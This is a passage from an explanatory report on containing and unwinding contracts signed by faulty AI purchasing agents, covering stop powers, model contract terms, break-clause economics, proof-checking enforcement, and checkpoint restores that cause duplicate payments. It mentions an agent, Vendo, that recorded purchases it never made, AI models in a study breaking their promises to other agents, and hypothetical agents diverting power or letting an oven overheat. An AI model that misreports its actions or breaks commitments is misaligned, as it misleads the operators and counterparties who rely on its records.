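While they waited, more tokens flowed from a reserve into the faulty program, raising the number at risk from 280,000 to about 480,000. At around $300 each, the added tokens exposed roughly another $60 million. The proposal's author withdrew it on October 6 because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP. A repair took effect on October 8, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). Users had returned about 163,000 tokens by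 mid-October, but roughly 200,000 were still missing.

A short calculation shows why the speed of the stop matters. Suppose a faulty agent agrees to *r* contracts a day, and each waits *h* days before it takes effect. The operator discovers the fault after *d* days, and its order to stop takes another *s* days to work. It can then cancel every contract still waiting, so the number that take effect is

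*r* × (*d* + *s* − *h*), or zero if that is negative

If an agent signs five orders a day, the detection lag is 20 days, the hold window is two days and the operator can stop the agent instantly, then 5 × (20 + 0 − 2) = 90 orders take effect and the operator can cancel the other 10. If the stop instruction also has to wait two days, 5 × (20 + 2 − 2) = 100 orders take effect, as many as with an instant stop and no hold window. If stopping takes seven days, as at Compound, 125 take effect.

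Stopping must therefore be faster than committing, so the operator should exempt stop orders from the hold window and let one person issue them immediately. The window should be short enough that the operator does not lose too many good deals. A day may be reasonable for a lease, but a bank's currency quote can expire in seconds, so the retailer has to limit the size of its forwards instead.

Critics of emergency powers object that people can abuse them. Many users of Compound disliked the idea of giving a small group the power to bypass a vote, even though Compound's competitor Aave had such a mechanism. At the retailer, a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could halt all ordering just before Christmas.

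The operator can reduce this risk by limiting the emergency power. The person who holds it should be able to block new signatures and cancel pending ones, but not sign contracts, make payments or raise limits. The block could lapse after a day unless a second person confirms it. It should not stop payments on existing contracts, because a retailer that stops paying its rent may default on the lease.

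Even a narrow power to stop orders or cancel a hedge can do damage. A shop with empty shelves in December may lose more than it would have on a few bad orders, and a cancelled hedge can be expensive if the euro rises the next day. But whoever stopped the orders can usually restart them the same afternoon, whereas a retailer would need the landlord's agreement to get out of a lease.

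## Writing exit terms into the contract, and what they cost

A right to leave a signed contract, unlike a hold window, needs the counterparty's agreement, and the counterparty will usually want something in return. A landlord might charge the retailer an extra $400 a month for the right to leave early. That is worth paying only if the retailer thinks there is a reasonable chance it will need to leave.

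### Model terms for unexpected actions

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides wording that businesses can copy into their contracts. It was written for a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL that is due to end in March 2027 (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). The version of May 28, 2026 is a working draft that the institute has not adopted. The European Commission is preparing its own model terms and began looking for expert advisers in April, according to *Experts to advise on AI-automated contract templates sought by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

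Exit terms belong in a framework agreement that two companies sign before their AI agents start trading, or in the rules of an online marketplace. They suit a supplier that may receive many orders from a retailer better than a landlord who signs one lease.

Under the draft, a company normally bears the legal effects of whatever its system does. The parties can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", which they can define in three ways.

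| Definition | An action is unexpected if it | Does it cover the retailer's 36-month lease? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Yes, if the contract limits leases to 12 months |
| B | Was not one the parties could reasonably expect, given the system and its purposes | Arguable |
| C | Deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract | Yes, if the retailer had set a 12-month limit |

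A limit in the contract is the easiest to prove, because both sides can read it. The user's settings are harder to prove, so the retailer would need a dated record of them. The draft also lets the parties require each user to guarantee that its settings match the contract. If a manager typed 120 months instead of 12, the agent would have followed its settings, but the retailer would have broken its guarantee.

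None of the definitions clearly covers the retailer's problem, which was a bad forecast. If the agent's objective was to arrange whatever the forecast required, the agent met it. A better objective would be something people can check, such as holding no more than two months' stock. An order that broke that limit would be easier to challenge.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner then offer four options for who bears the consequences of an unexpected outcome. They leave the choice to the parties, so the last column is only a suggestion.

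| Option | Does the unexpected action bind the user? | Notice | Suitable deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None required | Frequent orders that the seller's software can check against agreed limits |
| B | Yes, unless both sides agree otherwise after a review | The user must object promptly | Leases and other deals where the counterparty will not accept more |
| C | No, unless the user accepts it | The user must promptly reject or accept it | Unusual purchases that the user may want to keep |
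| D | No, if the user objects in time | The user must object promptly or the action binds it | Supply orders where the seller needs to know when to start work |

Option A is risky for a supplier, which could make goods and learn weeks later that the order was not binding. Option B protects the retailer least, because the retailer can ask for release but has no right to receive it. Option C does not specify what happens if the user sends neither notice.

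Options C and D could also let the retailer gamble at a bank's expense. Suppose its agent buys euros outside the agreed limits. The retailer could keep the trade if the euro rises and reject it if the euro falls. A bank would probably refuse these options or insist that the retailer decide within minutes.

The draft does not define "prompt", which matters to a retailer that took 20 days to find its fault. If the time runs from signature, an objection on day 20 is probably too late. If it runs from discovery, the objection may be in time, but the supplier may already have shipped. The parties should set a number of days and state when the count begins, for example two working days from discovery, but never more than 30 days from signature.

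Options A, C and D are more favorable to the operator than article 8 of the Model Law, because the operator does not have to show what the counterparty knew. But the terms bind only the two parties, so a supplier that has bought raw materials for a cancelled order still has to pay for them, and it will price in that risk.

### Exits that need no proof of a fault

A break clause would have helped the retailer more, because it lets a tenant leave on notice without proving that anything went wrong. A right to leave only if the agent turns out to be faulty would invite disputes, though it sounds like a smaller concession. The landlord could not check the agent, and the retailer could blame its software whenever it found cheaper premises. The break clause should let an employee give notice by e-mail, so that the retailer can still leave after switching the agent off.

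A right to reduce the supply order may be easier to get than a right to cancel it. At a loss of $6 on each surplus unit, a right to cut the order by 400 units a month on two months' notice would reduce the retailer's loss from $28,800 to $4,800 (2 × 400 × $6). The forward needs no exit clause, because an opposite trade can offset it. A right to cancel the forward would be a currency option, which the bank would charge for.

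A cancellation period lets a party withdraw within a few days of signing. It costs a landlord little, because the premises are off the market only briefly. But a five-day period would not have helped with contracts the retailer's agent signed in the first two weeks of its 20-day fault.

In *PACT*, Sharma (2026) proposes a technical version of an exit term for trade between agents. A third party or a program holds the buyer's payment in *escrow* and releases it to the seller unless someone proves a problem within a set period. This protects a buyer whose seller does bad work, but not a buyer that ordered the wrong thing.

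An operator can also have its agent accept deals subject to a named manager's approval. If the wording means there is no contract until the manager approves, either side can withdraw, and the landlord may let the premises to someone else in the meantime. If the wording binds the landlord while the retailer decides, the landlord will want a short deadline or a fee.

The condition should be part of a document template that the agent cannot edit. Employees need to know about the condition, because a retailer that moves in before the manager has decided may no longer be able to rely on it.

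### Contracts that name the agent

Some terms make a faulty agent harder to replace. The European Law Institute's draft lets the parties restrict which systems they may use, and offers four ways to define an "eligible" one:

- a list of named systems
- technical specifications
- functional requirements, meaning what the system must be able to do
- suitability for making or performing a contract

Suppose the supply contract lists version 4.1 of the retailer's agent. On day 20 the retailer installs version 4.2, which has a corrected forecast but is not on the list. The draft has three alternative terms. Under the first, the agreed terms do not cover anything version 4.2 does, and the ordinary law applies. Under the second, using version 4.2 is a breach of contract. Under the third, the retailer bears the legal effects of everything version 4.2 does and must compensate the supplier for any losses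 from its use. The retailer may also lose the right to object to unexpected outcomes.

The retailer could then comply with its contract by running the version it knows to be faulty. Corrigibility does not solve this problem, because the agent may accept being replaced and the supplier may still claim damages for the replacement.

The supplier may have good reasons to want a list. It may have tested its own software with version 4.1, and a new version could, for example, order in boxes instead of single units. The retailer can meet that concern without giving the supplier a veto:

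- Define the system by what it must do. If the supplier insists on a list, include later versions and replacements that meet the same requirements.
- Allow urgent corrections immediately, with notice to the supplier and a few test orders afterwards.
- State that switching the agent off is never a breach, and that employees can place orders and send notices themselves.
- Judge whether the system is eligible when the operator puts it into service, so that a later fault does not change the answer.

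The last point closes a gap in the draft, which excuses unexpected outcomes only when they come from an eligible system. Suppose the contract requires an agent that never orders more than 1,000 units a month, and a fault makes it order 5,000. The supplier could argue that exceeding the limit made the agent ineligible, which would leave the retailer without protection against the kind of fault it most needed protection from.

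Functional requirements can also be too narrow. If the contract requires the agent to answer every quote within two seconds, the retailer cannot add a hold window or require a manager's approval without breaching it.

### What a break clause is worth

Suppose the landlord offers the 36-month lease at $8,000 a month without a break clause, or at $8,400 with a right to leave at any time on three months' notice. Leaving immediately would cost the retailer 3 × $8,400 = $25,200 with the clause, compared with $78,000 without it. If the retailer stays for the full term, the clause costs it 36 × $400 = $14,400.

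Let *p* be the chance that the retailer needs to leave, and assume for now that the need arises at the start or never. The clause pays for itself on average if

*p* × ($78,000 − $25,200) > (1 − *p*) × $14,400

This is true when *p* is above about 21%. That would be a high failure rate for software, but *p* covers every reason for leaving, including weak sales.

If the need arises later, the clause saves less. The table includes the extra rent that the retailer has already paid by then.

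| When the retailer needs to leave | Cost with the clause | Cost without it | Chance above which the clause pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $25,200 | $78,000 | 21% |
| After 12 months | $30,000 | $66,000 | 29% |
| After 24 months | $34,800 | $54,000 | 43% |
| After 33 months | $38,400 | $24,000 | Never |

Local law and the rental market matter more than the timing. If nobody takes the premises, leaving the cheaper lease at the start costs $288,000, and the clause is worth its cost when the chance of leaving is above about 5%. The clause also makes the exit cost predictable, because the retailer would not have to find a new tenant. At signing, the lease with the clause would use $25,200 of a $60,000 exit-cost budget, even in a stress test.

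A retailer that probably won't leave could offer a fee instead of a higher rent. Suppose the rent stays at $8,000 and the retailer can leave on three months' notice by paying $30,000. Leaving at once then costs $54,000, and staying costs nothing extra. With a 10% chance of leaving at the start, the average cost is $5,400 with the fee, $7,800 with no clause and $15,480 with the higher rent.

The break clause doesn't remove the loss from an empty shop. On the first assumptions, the landlord loses the $52,800 that the retailer saves by leaving at the start, so at a 21% chance neither side gains on average. Both can gain if they disagree about the chance, or if the landlord can find a new tenant more easily than the retailer could. The landlord may also raise the price, suspecting that a retailer who asks for a break clause expects to use it.

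### Why it pays to wait for information

A break clause is useful only if the retailer later learns something that makes it want to leave. Economists have studied the value of keeping a choice open since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody could reverse the development and the benefits of preservation were uncertain. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) explains that preservation gains extra value once the decision-maker recognises that it may learn more. Arrow and Fisher called this *quasi-option value*.

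Suppose developing a valley is worth $100 million, and leaving it wild is equally likely to be worth $180 million or nothing. A planner who has to make a permanent decision today develops the valley, because $100 million is more than the $90 million that leaving it wild is worth on average.

Suppose research will reveal the valley's true value next year. The planner can wait, then keep the valley if it is worth $180 million and develop it if it is not. Ignoring the cost of a year's delay, waiting is worth ($180 million + $100 million) ÷ 2 = $140 million on average. The chance to learn raises the value of leaving the valley alone today from $90 million to $140 million, so the quasi-option value is $50 million. This does not require the planner to dislike risk, since the figures are plain averages.

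*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) relates this idea to a measure from investment theory, the value of the right to postpone an investment. In the example, that right is worth $40 million, the difference in value between waiting and making the best permanent choice today. This second measure is more useful for pricing a break clause, because the retailer has to compare the clause with the best lease it could sign without one.

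The extra value disappears if the operator cannot learn anything new or would not act on what it learned. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delaying a decision has no benefit if further information cannot resolve the uncertainty. A retailer that never compares its agent's forecasts with actual sales would pay $14,400 for a break clause without knowing when to use it.

Graham-Tomasi adds that the incentive to stay flexible grows with the quality of the information expected later. An operator will usually learn most about a new agent in its first few months. The retailer could therefore ask for a right to leave during the first year only, which should cost less than a right that lasts all three years.

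### The case for binding promises

Giving a tenant flexibility creates uncertainty for the landlord. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the ability to bind oneself can be an advantage. One of his examples is a company's "right" to be sued, which lets it make promises that others can rely on. Without that right, few people would lend the company money.

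Suppose the landlord would spend $50,000 fitting out the premises for a tenant that commits to three years. If the tenant can leave on three months' notice, the landlord may refuse to do the work or ask the tenant to pay for it. The break clause could then cost the retailer far more than $400 a month.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether binding agreements help AI agents cooperate. In the game, two copies of the same model cross a small board of coloured squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player can promise to supply chips for the other's later moves and then fail to do so. Players who reach the goal score 20 points plus 5 for each chip they have left, and the others score nothing.

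Six models played on 80 boards. On 20 boards each player could finish alone, on 20 each needed the other, and on 40 only one needed help. Without contracts, players failed to keep 32% of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

The players could also negotiate one of three kinds of contract before they moved. In the first, code transferred a chip when a player reached an agreed square. In the second, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and another model judged whether it covered each move. The third was a promise, written in code, to share points at the end.

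Coded contracts for squares raised the models' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each model needed the other, both finished 79% of the time with a coded contract, 61% without a contract, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but the models seem to have relied on them too heavily and turned down further trades they still needed.

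When only one player needed help, coded contracts for squares raised that player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's score. A landlord with several tenants waiting may similarly see little benefit in a deal that mainly helps the retailer.

The experiment supports Schelling's argument, but its conditions favoured commitment. The board did not change after the players signed, so no forecast could turn out to be wrong. A right to leave would therefore have had little value, on Arrow and Fisher's reasoning. Wyse and colleagues suggest that precise contracts may do worse when the parties cannot foresee every outcome, and they leave renegotiation to future work. They used models from 2025, mostly ran each board once, and never paired different models.

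The retailer can often protect the landlord's investment and still keep an exit. It could promise that, if it leaves early, it will repay the part of the $50,000 that the landlord has not yet recovered, counting an equal share as recovered in each of the 36 months. Leaving after 12 months would then cost an extra $33,333, and the payment would fall to zero by the end of the lease.

### Contracts that software enforces

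*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to make commitments that an agent cannot break. The parties write their agreement in a formal language. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the agreement. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

The agent has to consider everything it cannot see and everything that might happen. It may take an action only if, for every state *s* that satisfies the contract and matches the agent's information, every state *s′* that the action could lead to also satisfies the contract. For example, an agent that has committed €1,900 of a €2,000 travel budget cannot make a booking that might cost up to €150, even if the final bill would probably be €90.

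Ciliberto and colleagues prove four guarantees that hold for any agent, including a malicious one:

- The contract's constraints hold from its start until it closes.
- Settlement, such as paying the agent, begins only if the agreed goal has been met.
- The contract terminates only if an agreed condition for termination has occurred.
- If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

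The guarantees depend on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to be honest or competent. The table shows one way each could fail for a purchasing agent.

| Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The descriptions of the agent's tools cover everything the tools can do | A payment service adds an unlisted fee |
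| The Airlock's control routine starts the contract properly and keeps it within its terms | The routine starts a refund too late |
| The Airlock runs as designed | Someone changes an order after the check |
| The system's records match the world | The records omit a payment |
| The written constraints provide the protection the parties want | A budget leaves out cancellation fees |
| The agent cannot act outside the Airlock | The agent also has a company card |

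The retailer's bad forecast would not violate any of these assumptions. Its agent could prove that an order for 1,000 units stayed within every written limit, and the retailer would still have 400 units too many. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example, in which a contract requires a flight and a hotel but omits the requirement that their dates match. They also warn that reliable commitments can make threats more credible, and they leave open whether agents can find the proofs efficiently enough for practical use.

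The parties must write any exit into such a contract before it starts. In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent and puts the €300 fee in escrow. If the agent has not finished within 30 days, the Airlock refunds the family. But once the agent proves that it has arranged the trip, the family cannot block the payment, even if it realises it asked for the wrong trip. To keep that power, the family would have to include its own cancellation among the conditions for termination.

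Companies have begun to connect agents' contracts to software, though on a very small scale. In June 2026, ClawBank and Shodai announced that two incorporated AI agents had made and carried out a contract for a logo. ClawBank sets up companies and bank accounts for agents, and Shodai makes software for agreements. According to the companies' account, reported by Unchained, the agents negotiated the scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms, signed electronically, and linked the document to a *smart contract*, a program that carries out agreed terms automatically. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, said that nobody had scripted the deal and that the agents' only goal was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

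Both agents appear to have been ClawBank's, and a contract for a logo with a single milestone leaves little to undo. A three-year lease run on similar software would need more care. Shodai describes a system that moves automatically through states and transitions written in advance. If the legal text contains a break clause but the code has no matching step, the retailer could give valid notice while the program kept paying rent. Before signing, the retailer should run a test exit and check that the payments stop.

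## Unwinding an agent's contracts after a fault is found

An operator can lose its right to leave a contract by waiting too long, so it should settle its procedure for unwinding contracts before it finds a fault. The procedure should specify the order of steps, because repairing an agent too early can erase the evidence of what it did.

| Step | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop new signatures, but keep paying what is due | A new contract appears after the stop, or a counterparty sends a default notice |
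| 2. Copy the logs before repairing anything | The logs begin after the fault did |
| 3. List the open contracts from outside records | An invoice arrives for a contract that is not on the list |
| 4. Decide which contract to handle first | A deadline passes while staff work on a larger contract |
| 5. Give any notice that a right depends on | Nobody can prove that the counterparty received it |
| 6. Choose a way out of each contract | The counterparty makes a further claim after the exit |
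| 7. Restart the agent | It signs something it has already signed |

### Stop signing but keep paying

The operator should block the agent's access to signature, ordering and trading services before looking for the cause. Knight Capital's staff looked for the cause first and made things worse. The operator should also remove the agent's control of payments, but an employee has to take over any that fall due in the next few days.

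If the retailer cancels all its agent's passwords and does nothing else, it may miss the rent. The landlord could then end the lease or, under the harshest New York clauses, claim the full $288,000 at once. If the forward requires collateral, the bank can also make a *margin call*, a demand for cash when the trade has lost value, and may allow only a day or so to pay. If the retailer misses that deadline, it defaults on the forward.

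*The Law of Stop* (2026) imagines a much larger version of this problem, in which an agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and capacity takes days to return. In another scenario, an agent lets an oven overheat while the only person present is a child, who cannot stop it without an account. A shop assistant on a Sunday shift could be just as unable to stop an agent from signing contracts, so someone on every shift should be able to block new signatures.

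Paying the rent can look like accepting the lease. If the retailer plans to argue that the lease doesn't bind it, it should stay out of the premises and tell the landlord in writing that it is paying under protest and reserves its rights. The Uniform Commercial Code expressly allows such a reservation for sales of goods. Withholding the rent could put the retailer in breach, just as Quoine breached its contracts by reversing trades.

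Blocking an agent does not recall requests it has already sent. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply. The operator pauses the agent, but the request may still be waiting at the payment provider, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply was lost. The operator has to find out whether more money can still leave and how much already has.

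Their solution is a payment service that records each payment before authorising it. To finalise the record, the service blocks new entries and waits until every recorded payment has either completed or become impossible. A timeout or a request to cancel is not enough. Nandi and colleagues proved, with a computer checking each step, that no further payment can occur after the record is finalised and that truthful reports on the recorded payments give a complete account. The service determined the payment's status in 768 of 864 simulated sequences of events and correctly left it open in the other 96. They have not tested it with a real payment provider.

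The retailer's equivalent of a waiting payment is a document that the other side has not yet signed, which it should void immediately.

### Save the logs, then list the contracts

The retailer should copy the agent's instructions, forecasts, messages, tool calls and approvals, and note which version of the model was running. It may need them to prove that it had set a 12-month limit on leases, or to claim against the company that supplied the agent. If that company deletes logs after 30 days and the fault began 20 days ago, the retailer has ten days left to save the record of how it began. Courts can penalise a business that lets evidence disappear once it expects a lawsuit, so the retailer should have automatic deletion switched off.

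Logs are useful for finding people to call, but they are not a reliable list of the agent's contracts. Vendo, the agent that bought conference supplies for *Fortune*, recorded purchases it had never made. Even accurate records can be incomplete. The proof by Nandi and colleagues assumes that every payment goes through their service. A purchase made another way, such as with a company card, would be missing from the service's records, yet they would still look complete.

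The operator should therefore build the list from records that the agent cannot change. Payment records would not show any of the retailer's three contracts, so the retailer would have to check at least three other sources: the signature service for the lease, the bank's trade confirmations for the forward, and the supplier's order confirmation for the supply order.

The operator should search back to the last date the agent was known to be working properly, which may be well before the first bad contract. The operator should also ask everyone the agent dealt with to confirm what is outstanding, since an exchange of e-mails can form a contract without any signature service. Some counterparties may overstate what the agent agreed to, and the saved messages are the best check on their claims.

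### The retailer's order of work on day 20

Any deadline that falls within hours comes first. After that, the retailer should compare what it would lose by leaving each contract for later:

cost of waiting = payments made meanwhile + exit cost later − exit cost now

On the earlier assumptions, waiting through the first month to leave the lease costs the retailer $7,000, the rent a new tenant would have paid. The exit cost falls from $78,000 to $77,000 over that month, but the retailer also pays $8,000 in rent. Looking only at the exit cost would therefore make waiting seem to save money.

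| Order | Contract | Exit cost now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Currency forward | $40,000 | $10,000 for each cent the euro falls, possibly within a day |
| 2 | Supply order | $72,000 | $14,000 for each month's delivery that goes unsold |
| 3 | Lease | $78,000 | $7,000 a month |

The retailer should deal with the forward first, even though it is the cheapest contract to exit, because the exit cost can change fastest and a single trade can lock it in. A retailer has no reason to bet on the exchange rate, even if waiting might cost nothing on average because the euro could as easily rise as fall. Before trading, it should check how many euros it still needs. If the corrected forecast calls for €600,000, it should offset only the other €400,000, at a loss of $16,000 if the forward rate is $1.06. It should also get a quote from a second bank, because the first knows which way the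 retailer has to trade.

The retailer should call the supplier the same day. Until the supplier buys materials or starts production, which could happen within days, it may agree to a smaller order at little cost to itself. Finding a new tenant will take months whatever the retailer does, so starting the search on day 22 instead of day 20 costs only about $500.

A notice deadline could change this order. If a break clause required notice by that evening, the retailer should send the notice before calling the bank.

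### Giving notice and choosing a way out

Break clauses, renewal terms and rights to object to an unexpected outcome can depend on prompt notice. An employee should send the notice by the method and to the address that the contract specifies, and keep proof of delivery. The notice should contain only what is necessary, because an apologetic e-mail confirming that the agent "signed for us" could undermine a later argument that the agent had no authority.

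The retailer does best to keep buying the units it can still use, such as 600 of the 1,000 a month. Reselling the other 400 would lose it $28,800 over the year, but the supplier may know buyers who would pay more. Suppose the retailer pays the supplier $20,000 to cancel the 4,800 surplus units, and the supplier sells them elsewhere for $16 each. The retailer saves $8,800 compared with reselling them itself, and the supplier receives $96,800 instead of the $96,000 it was owed for them.

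The lease may offer more room for a deal. A landlord with a tenant ready to pay $7,000 a month from the first day would lose $36,000 over the term by releasing the retailer. The retailer expects to lose $78,000 if it has to find a tenant itself. Both would gain from a payment anywhere between those figures. If the landlord refuses, the retailer can sublet or assign the lease if its terms allow.

Breaching a contract should usually be the operator's last option. A breach can make future rent due at once or let a bank close other trades, and the operator loses control of the timing. Breaching makes more sense when the damages are clearly smaller than the cost of performing and the contract has no clauses that trigger these consequences.

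However the retailer exits the contract, it should get a written release. As Waghmare and Sufi point out, a refund alone does not show that an action's consequences are limited. A supplier could return a deposit and still claim for the materials it bought.

### Why restoring an earlier checkpoint is dangerous

Once the forecast is fixed, the retailer might want to restore the agent to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its memory and progress, from before the fault. But the restored agent would have no record of the contracts it had signed since then, so it might order the 600 units a month that the retailer needs on top of the 1,000 already coming. The surplus would rise from 400 units a month to 1,000, and the loss on reselling it from $28,800 to $72,000.

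Banks and other services often catch repeated requests by their reference numbers. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can fail with agents. An ordinary program that retries a payment sends the same number again, but a language model writes the request afresh and may make up a new one. In the paper's example, an agent sends Bob $500 and then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. Bob's service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent restarts from a checkpoint saved before the transfer and pays Bob another $500, which the bank treats as a new transaction.

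One experiment tested the effect of restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint, using the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while ten trials without a restore produced none. Restoring could also let the agent reuse a manager's single-use approval. This succeeded in both trials where the service checked only whether the approval was genuine, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals.

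Saving checkpoints at a different moment doesn't solve the problem. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between the action and the save. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first. An agent that acts first may pay twice, while one that saves first may skip a payment because the record already shows it as done.

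Those rates apply only when a failure occurs at exactly the wrong moment. In 1,735 runs on ordinary benchmark tasks, Wu and colleagues found 40 in which restoring a checkpoint made the agent lose track of an outside effect, although few of the tasks could have had such an effect. A restored agent can also lose the identifier it needs to reverse an action. In one of their examples, an agent creates a cloud password, forgets it after a restore and creates another, leaving the first active and untracked.

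ACRFence is a proposed remedy. It would sit between the agent and its tools and keep a log of irreversible calls outside the agent's memory, including each call's details and the branch of work it belonged to. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log:

- If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier response without sending anything.
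- If it differs in substance, such as a new recipient, ACRFence blocks it, shows the earlier call and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch.
- If it would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, so their experiments demonstrate the problem but don't test the solution. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or that an attacker could fool it. Repeat orders may be especially hard to judge. The design treats timestamps as details that are expected to change between runs, but in a monthly order the date may be the only thing that distinguishes October's delivery from September's. The agent could receive September's confirmation again while October's goods never arrive. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) classes its own system, REMIT, as the same kind of remedy.

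Restoring a checkpoint may still make sense if the agent's memory is full of bad forecasts. The operator should then load the rebuilt list of contracts into the agent and cancel its old approvals before letting it sign again. Ordinary software, not the model, should assign each approved purchase one reference number, so that a retry carries the same number.

### Disputes and the Legal Context Protocol

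If the two sides can't agree on how to end the contract, a court or an arbitrator has to decide, and may first need to work out which terms applied. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, gives the example of a purchasing agent that buys data from an Indian supplier within seconds. Half the files turn out to be corrupted, and the buyer has proof that it paid but no record of the terms.

The Legal Context Protocol is an open standard meant to supply that record. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that provides private dispute resolution, launched it with the technology company Integra Ledger on June 24, 2026. A seller puts a small file that links to its terms at a fixed address on its website. Only the link is compulsory, according to the protocol's *The Standard*. Three more levels are optional, and the protocol's examples match each to a type of deal.

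| Level | What the seller provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms at a known address | One cheap request to an online service |
| 2 | A fingerprint of the terms | A recurring plan |
| 3 | Terms that the buyer must sign | An annual minimum spend |
| 4 | Links to services such as arbitration and escrow | A purchase whose buyer requires an institutional way to settle disputes |

The fingerprint is a code computed from the document, and any change to the document changes the code. Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the terms, computes their fingerprint and stops if it doesn't match the one the seller quoted. The payment record includes the fingerprint. Each side has to keep its copy of the terms, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its fingerprint. The parties can record their choice of governing law and how they will settle disputes.

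The third level would be the natural choice for the retailer's supply order. A fingerprint attached only to payments would have been little use on day 20, when the retailer had not yet paid for anything.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable" but makes it possible to prove what the parties agreed. The association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* says the protocol also does not solve model mistakes or doubts about an agent's authority. A perfect record of the retailer's lease would mainly help the landlord, by proving that the agent accepted 36 months. But it would help the retailer if the landlord later produced a version without the agreed break clause.

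Developers can download the specification and sample software, but there is little sign of live use. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists 17 other founding contributors, including Google, IBM and Wayfair, but names no company that uses the protocol for real transactions. Four Pillars, which may hold investments in related projects, notes that nothing forces sellers to adopt the protocol and that OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase are not founding contributors. Commerce protocols backed by OpenAI, Stripe and Google already have a field for a link to the terms, so their developers could add fingerprints without adopting the new standard. Until sellers settle on one system, an operator can have its own software save a dated copy of the terms its agent accepts.
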